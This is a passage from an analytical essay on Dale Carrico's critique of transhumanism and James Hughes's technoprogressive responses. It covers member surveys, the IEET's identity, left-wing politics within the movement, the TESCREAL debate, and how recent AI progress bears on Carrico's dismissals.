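Carrico's question about which information counts is harder to answer. If a person is a living body, a perfect copy of that person's memories might be somebody else, and this view doesn't depend on anything supernatural. Prisco's assumption doesn't exclude it. The assumption also shows at most that uploading and revival are not ruled out, which falls far short of showing that they are likely.

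Prisco wrote a further response, and the IEET linked to it at the end of Carrico's piece. Even if Prisco was right about uploading, that would not have answered Carrico's political charges, since people can organise undemocratically around a true prediction. Transhumanism also does not depend on uploading, as another transhumanist argued on the IEET site in 2010 in reply to a different critic who had assumed that it did.

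### Keeping the faith without the superlatives

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, was more sympathetic to Carrico. A week after the IEET announced Carrico's departure, Cannon (2008) wrote in *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude* that Carrico knew transhumanism better than any other opponent that he knew of, and reported "many areas of agreement".

In his January 2009 reply, Cannon argued that transhumanists could do without superlativity. He compared them with believers whose gods are still progressing. Such believers don't claim that their gods are already perfect, so objections to absolute perfection don't apply to them. In the same way, Carrico's comparison with God doesn't apply to transhumanists who hope only for people to become much more capable.

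Cannon also denied that transhumanism without its superlatives is only ordinary support for healthcare and bodily autonomy. He thought it would still have myths and a religious attitude that move people who would otherwise do nothing. He expected something like transhumanism or Mormonism to outlast any ideology of "eloquent moderation". Ryan Lanham made a more secular version of the argument in the message Bauwens replied to in 2009. He wrote that every ideological group exaggerates, and that exaggeration starts debates that move people forward. Lanham found the transhumanist vision exciting and hoped technology would help with his diabetes, but he did not believe the vision was true.

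Cannon shows that something distinctive would remain, but it includes much of what Carrico objected to. He says such ideologies get their power to move people from what Carrico considered their "cult-like attributes", but that power can serve bad politics as easily as good. His defence also fits poorly with that of Hughes, who told Roux that "transhumanism is not a religion". Hughes's modest version is easier to defend, but it gives people less reason to join a movement than Cannon's, which Carrico would have recognised as faith.

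### Objections to Carrico's manner

Prisco had complained in 2007 that Carrico's tone and language were needlessly insulting. Carrico answered that he was describing general tendencies, and that people who felt insulted had decided for themselves that the description fitted them. This is hard to accept, because he called the people he was describing "Robot Cultists". Bauwens thought Carrico's criticism valuable but also regretted his "rhetorical excesses". Bauwens presumed these came from Carrico's many years as a transhumanist, but Carrico had been warning against the label since 2004.

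Other readers couldn't follow Carrico. Under his February 2009 reply to Hughes, Mike Treder quoted a sentence that he said had taken him about ten readings, and suggested that Carrico would find more agreement if he used fewer syllables. Carrico answered amiably that the sentence seemed clear to him and that his attempts to simplify usually made things worse. He said he was always replying to objections in his own head, and that perhaps other people would have to translate him. The sentence made his main point against Hughes, that no politics of technology is neutral. Because it was hard to read, a reader could easily miss the argument and remember the insults.

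A later post at The New Atlantis criticized the phrase "Robot Cultists". The writer thought one of Carrico's rants against transhumanist wishful thinking was "pretty much spot-on", but argued that transhumanists care more about biological enhancement than about robots and AI, that the comparison with cults is mostly wrong, and that repeating the phrase made Carrico sound as insular as his targets.

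The third objection is only about style, but the first bears on the dispute with Hughes. If enhancement defines transhumanists, Hughes had good reason to treat singularitarians as one group among several. A commenter disagreed, arguing that transhumanists were counting on superhuman AI to deliver everything else, including uploading and reviving frozen bodies: "Without it, the party is over." A supporter of freezing the dead replied that this didn't describe him and that he considered belief in such AI a delusion. Carrico's wider argument doesn't depend on who was right, because he also attacked promises of endless life and abundance.

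The comparison with cults goes further than Carrico's more careful wording. In his summary for Re-public, which the P2P Foundation reprinted, he said only that some transhumanist organisations were "disturbingly similar to cults". Someone could check that claim by looking at how those particular organisations treat their leaders, their critics and the members who leave.

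## The evidence on the points in dispute

Carrico and Hughes disagreed about principles and also about facts, including how many transhumanists were on the left. The WTA collected figures on this by asking its members.

### How many transhumanists were on the left

Hughes ran three surveys of the WTA's members in the 2000s. In January 2006 Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, posted the political results of the first two to a transhumanist mailing list. Grouped as he grouped them, they come to:

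| How members described their politics | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian, including "European Liberal" | 23% | 22% |
| Socialist, including left anarchists and communists | 14% | 17% |
| Progressive, including greens, social democrats and US-style liberals | 21% | 21% |
| Moderate | 7% | 8% |
| Conservative | 4% | 2% |
| "Upwinger" or advocate of a future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
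| Not political | 15% | 12% |

The socialists and progressives together were 35% of respondents in 2003 and 38% in 2005. They were a minority, but not a tiny one, and they well outnumbered the libertarians. Leaving out the "European Liberals", who are often fairly moderate, cuts the libertarian share to 17% in 2003 and 15% in 2005.

Hughes published these figures to show how small the left was, after critics had called the WTA a socialist organisation. He answered that the left was under 40%, even counting everyone from US liberals to communists. Many years later, in Technoprogressive Hub's *Left Transhumanism*, an interview with the socialist transhumanist Luis Arroyo, he used much the same numbers to show how large the left had been. He said that libertarians were "only about 20 percent globally" and that about 40% of members were left-wing in some sense. Hughes had a side in this argument,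 so it helps his credibility that he gave similar numbers for opposite purposes.

The samples are harder to judge. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes 2007) reports that more than 1,100 members answered the first two surveys between them, and dates the first to 2004. About 45% lived in the United States, which Hughes said roughly matched the membership. But the sample could still be politically skewed if left-wingers were keener to fill in a questionnaire from him. The Terasem Survey, a later poll that he didn't run, provides some check on this. According to its author's report on the IEET site, transhumanists were alike in almost everything except politics, where no camp had an overwhelming majority and a large contingent of libertarians and anarchists clashed with everyone else.

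Carrico called transhumanists who wanted a basic income a "vanishingly small minority", and a list of political labels doesn't show how many wanted one. If he meant that left-wing transhumanists in general were rare, the surveys contradict him.

The evidence supports Carrico better on the Singularity, which he thought nearly all transhumanists believed in somehow. Reynolds (2008), a critic of the movement, noted with surprise in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* that almost a third of respondents to the WTA's third survey, released in January 2008, expected new technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". That is far from nearly all, but the survey described a strong version of the belief. In 2013 the IEET asked its readers a looser question about singularitarianism. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes 2013) reports that only a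 third of the transhumanists among them were hostile or indifferent to it. Yet barely half of its supporters expected a cataclysmic change by 2050, and Hughes admitted that it wasn't clear what the rest had in mind. So sympathy for the idea was common, as Carrico said, but the apocalyptic forecast that Hughes wanted to disown was a minority view.

In "The Funhouse Mirror Has Two Faces" (Amor Mundi, 2013), Carrico called transhumanism a marginal fandom that was typically "white, male, elite". He was right about at least the first two, and they were also true of the movement's left. In the IEET's 2013 reader survey, 91% of those who called themselves technoprogressive were white and 91% were men. Half had a postgraduate or professional degree. None of these figures measures money or influence.

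Hughes also came to think that the left had gained little from its numbers. He said that libertarians and singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the WTA's board and pushed the left out, and that money from the billionaire investor Peter Thiel then helped them dominate the movement. He told Arroyo that when Thiel's money began to arrive, people started talking about seasteading, the founding of settlements at sea beyond the reach of governments. Hughes wanted new longevity treatments to be available to everybody, "not just people who fly to an offshore island".

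This testimony comes from someone on the losing side. If it is accurate, the left was the larger camp and still lost control, as Carrico had expected of any movement that claims to be neutral between left and right. Although the surveys count against his description of the membership, later events somewhat support his view of the movement's politics.

### Whether the IEET was transhumanist under another name

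Carrico thought the institute's name was part of a pattern. In April 2015, he wrote on Amor Mundi that Bostrom had created the WTA, the IEET and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute one after another, with much the same concerns and many of the same people. He said each had moved further away from the transhumanist label in the hope of attracting more mainstream funders and more respectable attention.

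Hughes's own account of the founding is close to this. In a November 2016 letter to supporters on the IEET site, he wrote that the institute began as a left-of-centre think tank working "in tandem" with the WTA. It brought together transhumanists who agreed that governments should exist, be democratic and provide public goods, which he said limited infighting. He added that leaving "transhumanism" out of the name let other intellectuals take part without the movement's "stigma and fractious politics".

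The two men therefore agree about what was done, and the remaining question is whether it was a disguise. If it was, it was easy to see through, because Hughes signed his emails in 2006 as executive director of both organisations, and anyone who looked up the institute could see who had founded it. But the institute's name could still have hidden the connection from people who didn't look it up, and Hughes says plainly that the transhumanist label would have put some of them off.

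The institute's audience was mostly but not entirely transhumanist. About two-thirds of the technoprogressives in the 2013 survey strongly supported transhumanism, and about a third belonged to groups like Humanity+. Others were indifferent or hostile to the movement. The more than 400 respondents were readers who chose to answer, so the survey shows who was reading the site, not what the institute's fellows believed.

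One of the fellows was Ramez Naam, the author of *More Than Human*, a book in favour of biological enhancement. Carrico's 2015 post was about an argument the two had just had on Twitter. Carrico had called Naam a transhumanist, and Naam answered that he didn't use the word, which he found "highly divisive & misleading". Carrico pointed out that Naam had accepted an award from the WTA for contributions to transhumanism, and asked whether he now regretted it and whether the label was untrue or only uncomfortable.

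Naam didn't answer the question about the award. He said that he was still enthusiastic about using technology, with some care, to improve the human condition, and that most people want such technologies if they are safe and affordable. He argued that the transhumanist label separates its users from the public and makes things sound weird that will later seem normal. His example was in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which people once called making "test tube babies". Carrico replied that what Naam was describing is called healthcare. He added that transhumanists had nothing to do with IVF, and that the success of one strange-sounding treatment doesn't mean that every imagined treatment will work.

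Carrico is right about IVF, but Naam was making a smaller claim, using IVF to explain why he avoided a word. Naam then quoted an old passage in which Carrico had praised his book and, Naam said, had given the very reason he disliked the word. Carrico answered that he was "still paying for being too nice early on to transhumanists, thinking them educable". He explained in the post that he had once been friendly with a few of the more scholarly socialists among them, and had softened his criticisms hoping to talk them out of their worst ideas. This is probably true, but it leaves out that in 2004 he also agreed with them about a good deal, including the freedom to modify one's own body.

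Carrico argued more convincingly that what people call themselves doesn't settle what they are, because their assumptions, their citations and the people they associate with also count. He saw that this raised a question about himself, since he had spent years publishing in transhumanist venues. He answered that he had been criticising the ideas there, while Naam was using them. Whether someone criticises or uses the ideas seems the right test, so a fellowship at the IEET proves little by itself. The institute's founders and most of its readers were transhumanist, as was its original purpose, but it also gave a platform to people who weren't, including Carrico.

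### Left-wing politics inside the movement

The most serious attempt to give the movement a left-wing programme came after Carrico had left. At a transhumanist conference in Paris in November 2014, a small caucus wrote what Hughes (2014), in *Technoprogressive Declaration*, called "a statement of common principles". He drafted it with members of the French transhumanist association, David Wood of the London Futurists and Amon Twyman, who represented the Institute for Social Futurism. The statement opens: "The world is unacceptably unequal and dangerous."

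Hughes later wrote that dozens of futurist groups and hundreds of individuals had endorsed the declaration. Participants at the conference's 2017 meeting in Brussels recommitted themselves to it, and a press release on Wood's blog, dw2, described transhumanists from 20 countries as united around a technoprogressive statement. Signing a declaration takes little effort, but these signatures would be unlikely if the left were a negligible part of the movement.

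The Technoprogressive Declaration's drafters didn't all understand it the same way. In IEET's *Transvision 2014, the Technoprogressive Declaration, & the ISF*, Twyman offered it in a spirit of "transcending the traditional politics of Left and Right where possible". Hughes took it to mean that technoprogressives should organise as a visible tendency and work with progressive parties outside the futurist subculture.

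Many futurists preferred to found their own parties. The writer Zoltan Istvan started a Transhumanist Party in the United States in 2014 to run for president, and Twyman helped build one in Britain. Hughes credited some of these efforts with getting previously unpolitical futurists to debate policy. In the 2016 letter, he wrote that others had gone into "cults of personality and dead-end projects". He concluded that transhumanism is "far too limited to build a political project around" unless it is grounded in the older history of political thought. He added that attempts to get beyond left and right always end up somewhere on the political map, and he thought Thiel's support for Donald Trump that year showed how much a left-wing alternative was needed.

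This is very nearly what Carrico had told Hughes in 2009. Hughes didn't present it as a change of mind, and wrote that events had "justified our suspicion". That is fair, since he had always wanted a political programme as well as a transhumanist one. But in 2009 he was defending the big tent, and by 2016 he was asking supporters who were uncomfortable with a more focused politics to say so.

The letter also supports what Carrico had always said, that nobody needs a transhumanist organisation to campaign for the institute's causes. Hughes went through its five programmes and found that single-issue organisations now promoted most of these causes "more ably". He would answer that somebody had to raise them first. He pointed out that basic income had gone from a marginal idea to one that party platforms included. That is true, but plenty of other people were arguing for it, and an institute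 running on "a couple of tens of thousands of dollars a year" can't claim much of the credit.

Hughes proposed that the IEET concentrate on building a technoprogressive tendency. The same month, in the interview on politics under Trump, he told a journalist he hoped it could do what the Fabians, a British socialist society, had done for the Labour movement, laying the intellectual groundwork before a mass politics existed to use it. The institute's readers seem to have been moving the same way. The IEET's *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* (2017) found the technoprogressives a little more radical than in 2013 and much less likely to call themselves Democrats or liberals.

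In May 2025 the IEET launched a newsletter for its new Technoprogressive Hub, which also publishes interviews and a weekly discussion. A year later, IEET (2026) reported that the Hub had been discussing proposals from the congressman Ro Khanna and the congressional candidate Alex Bores, including a universal basic income, progressive taxes and sovereign wealth funds. It also announced a London conference for that September to draw up a global policy agenda. Both politicians are ordinary left-of-centre figures, and most of the policies are ordinary for that part of politics. The newsletter shows the institute's interest in them but gives no evidence that either politician is interested in the institute.

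Some people are still trying to make room for the left inside the movement. Arroyo, a member of the Democratic Socialists of America, became vice chairman of the Transhumanist Party's New York branch expecting to create a small left-wing space in a mostly libertarian party. He told Hughes that he had found more allies than he expected and that the party was drifting left, although its libertarian leadership could be difficult. He also said that billionaires had so shaped the movement's image that left-wingers were quickly put off.

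Left-wing politics grew inside the movement, but leftists never controlled its money or reputation, and the best-known of them eventually looked for allies elsewhere. He still wanted a name and an organised tendency, which Carrico thought was the original mistake.

### The TESCREAL critique

A newer attack on the movement resembles Carrico's. The philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that this bundle of ideologies has its roots in eugenics and drives the race to build artificial general intelligence.

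Torres, like Carrico, had been close to the institute. Hughes's 2016 letter lists Torres among the rising intellectuals the IEET had helped promote. But Torres's route was less direct. In an interview with Sirius, Torres recalled encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s as a critic, and writing against it in a second published paper, before coming to support it for a time.

Hughes and Eli Sennesh, a neuroscience researcher, answered in an essay called "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They objected that critics were treating very different philosophies as one reactionary package pushed by a Silicon Valley cabal, a style of explanation they thought always misleads. They argued that the left needs its own futurism and loses it by handing the whole subject to the right. They made their case again on the left-wing podcast Bungacast, in *Are We Living in Fast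 Times?* (2025). Ozy Brennan, who has no stake in left futurism, also doubts that the label explains much. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes it as covering a loosely connected group of beliefs.

Hughes can't dismiss the criticism about money so easily, since he has said himself that billionaires changed the movement. He mainly disagrees about whether the ideas belong to their funders, and his surveys are decent evidence that they don't.

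The same objection applies to Carrico when he lists Bostrom's institutions and counts the familiar people in them, but not to his main argument, which depends only on the claim that no politics of technology is neutral. Because that argument doesn't require the members of the bundle to share an ancestry or conspire, it is harder to refute by pointing out, as Hughes and Sennesh do, that they disagree with each other.

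### Machine intelligence

In the comments under *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* in 2009, a reader feared that Hughes wanted to set up "Turing Police", the force that keeps artificial intelligences in check in William Gibson's fiction. Carrico replied, "The Robot God is total bunkum, so who cares?" He said that governments could properly regulate software that spread costs and benefits unfairly, but that bringing thinking machines into it just "activates irrational passions without clarifying anything".

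Carrico's dismissal of human-level AI has aged badly. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. By late 2026 AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected AI to overtake human researchers within years rather than decades, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had long given about even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Carrico would point out that Legg builds these systems for a living, and forecasts can be wrong, but what these systems have already done shows that the subject wasn't bunkum.

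The evidence most weakens the first of Carrico's five charges, that superlative talk is so exaggerated that it distorts public debate. On AI, the people he mocked were closer to the truth than he was. His advice not to argue about distant technologies in advance also looks worse. In 2013 Hughes was already asking whether internet off-switches, which might help contain a dangerous AI, would also give governments like China's more control over the net. That is a real political question, and it was useful to have someone thinking about it early.

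Recent progress in AI gives less support to the rest of the superlative programme. A machine's ability to prove theorems doesn't show that anyone can live for a thousand years, or that a copy of your mind would be you. Carrico still insisted in 2015 that a scan of a self isn't that self, and the recent advances don't settle the question.

Carrico's warning that talk of existential risk gives people an excuse to bypass democracy is harder to judge. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum in Washington on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. An elected socialist raising the danger in public is the opposite of what Carrico feared, but others could still use the same danger to keep decisions away from voters.

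The charges about power apply whether or not the machines work, and if anything matter more when they do. Arroyo told Hughes that the left's most legitimate objection to new data centres was the sense that AI was being built "by and for the billionaire class", and that public ownership and environmental standards might change how people felt about the centres. Hughes was uneasy about opposing data centres wholesale. Neither was simply for or against AI, because whether to support it depends on the terms on which it is built, as Carrico had argued about technology in general.

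The IEET newsletter of May 2026 summarised a talk by Hughes in similar language, describing whether people will govern the algorithms as "a question of political power, not technological destiny". That statement is consistent with Carrico's views. He would have found it harder to accept the summary's claim that algorithmic governance is "more fixable than biased human institutions", because somebody has to decide what counts as fixed.
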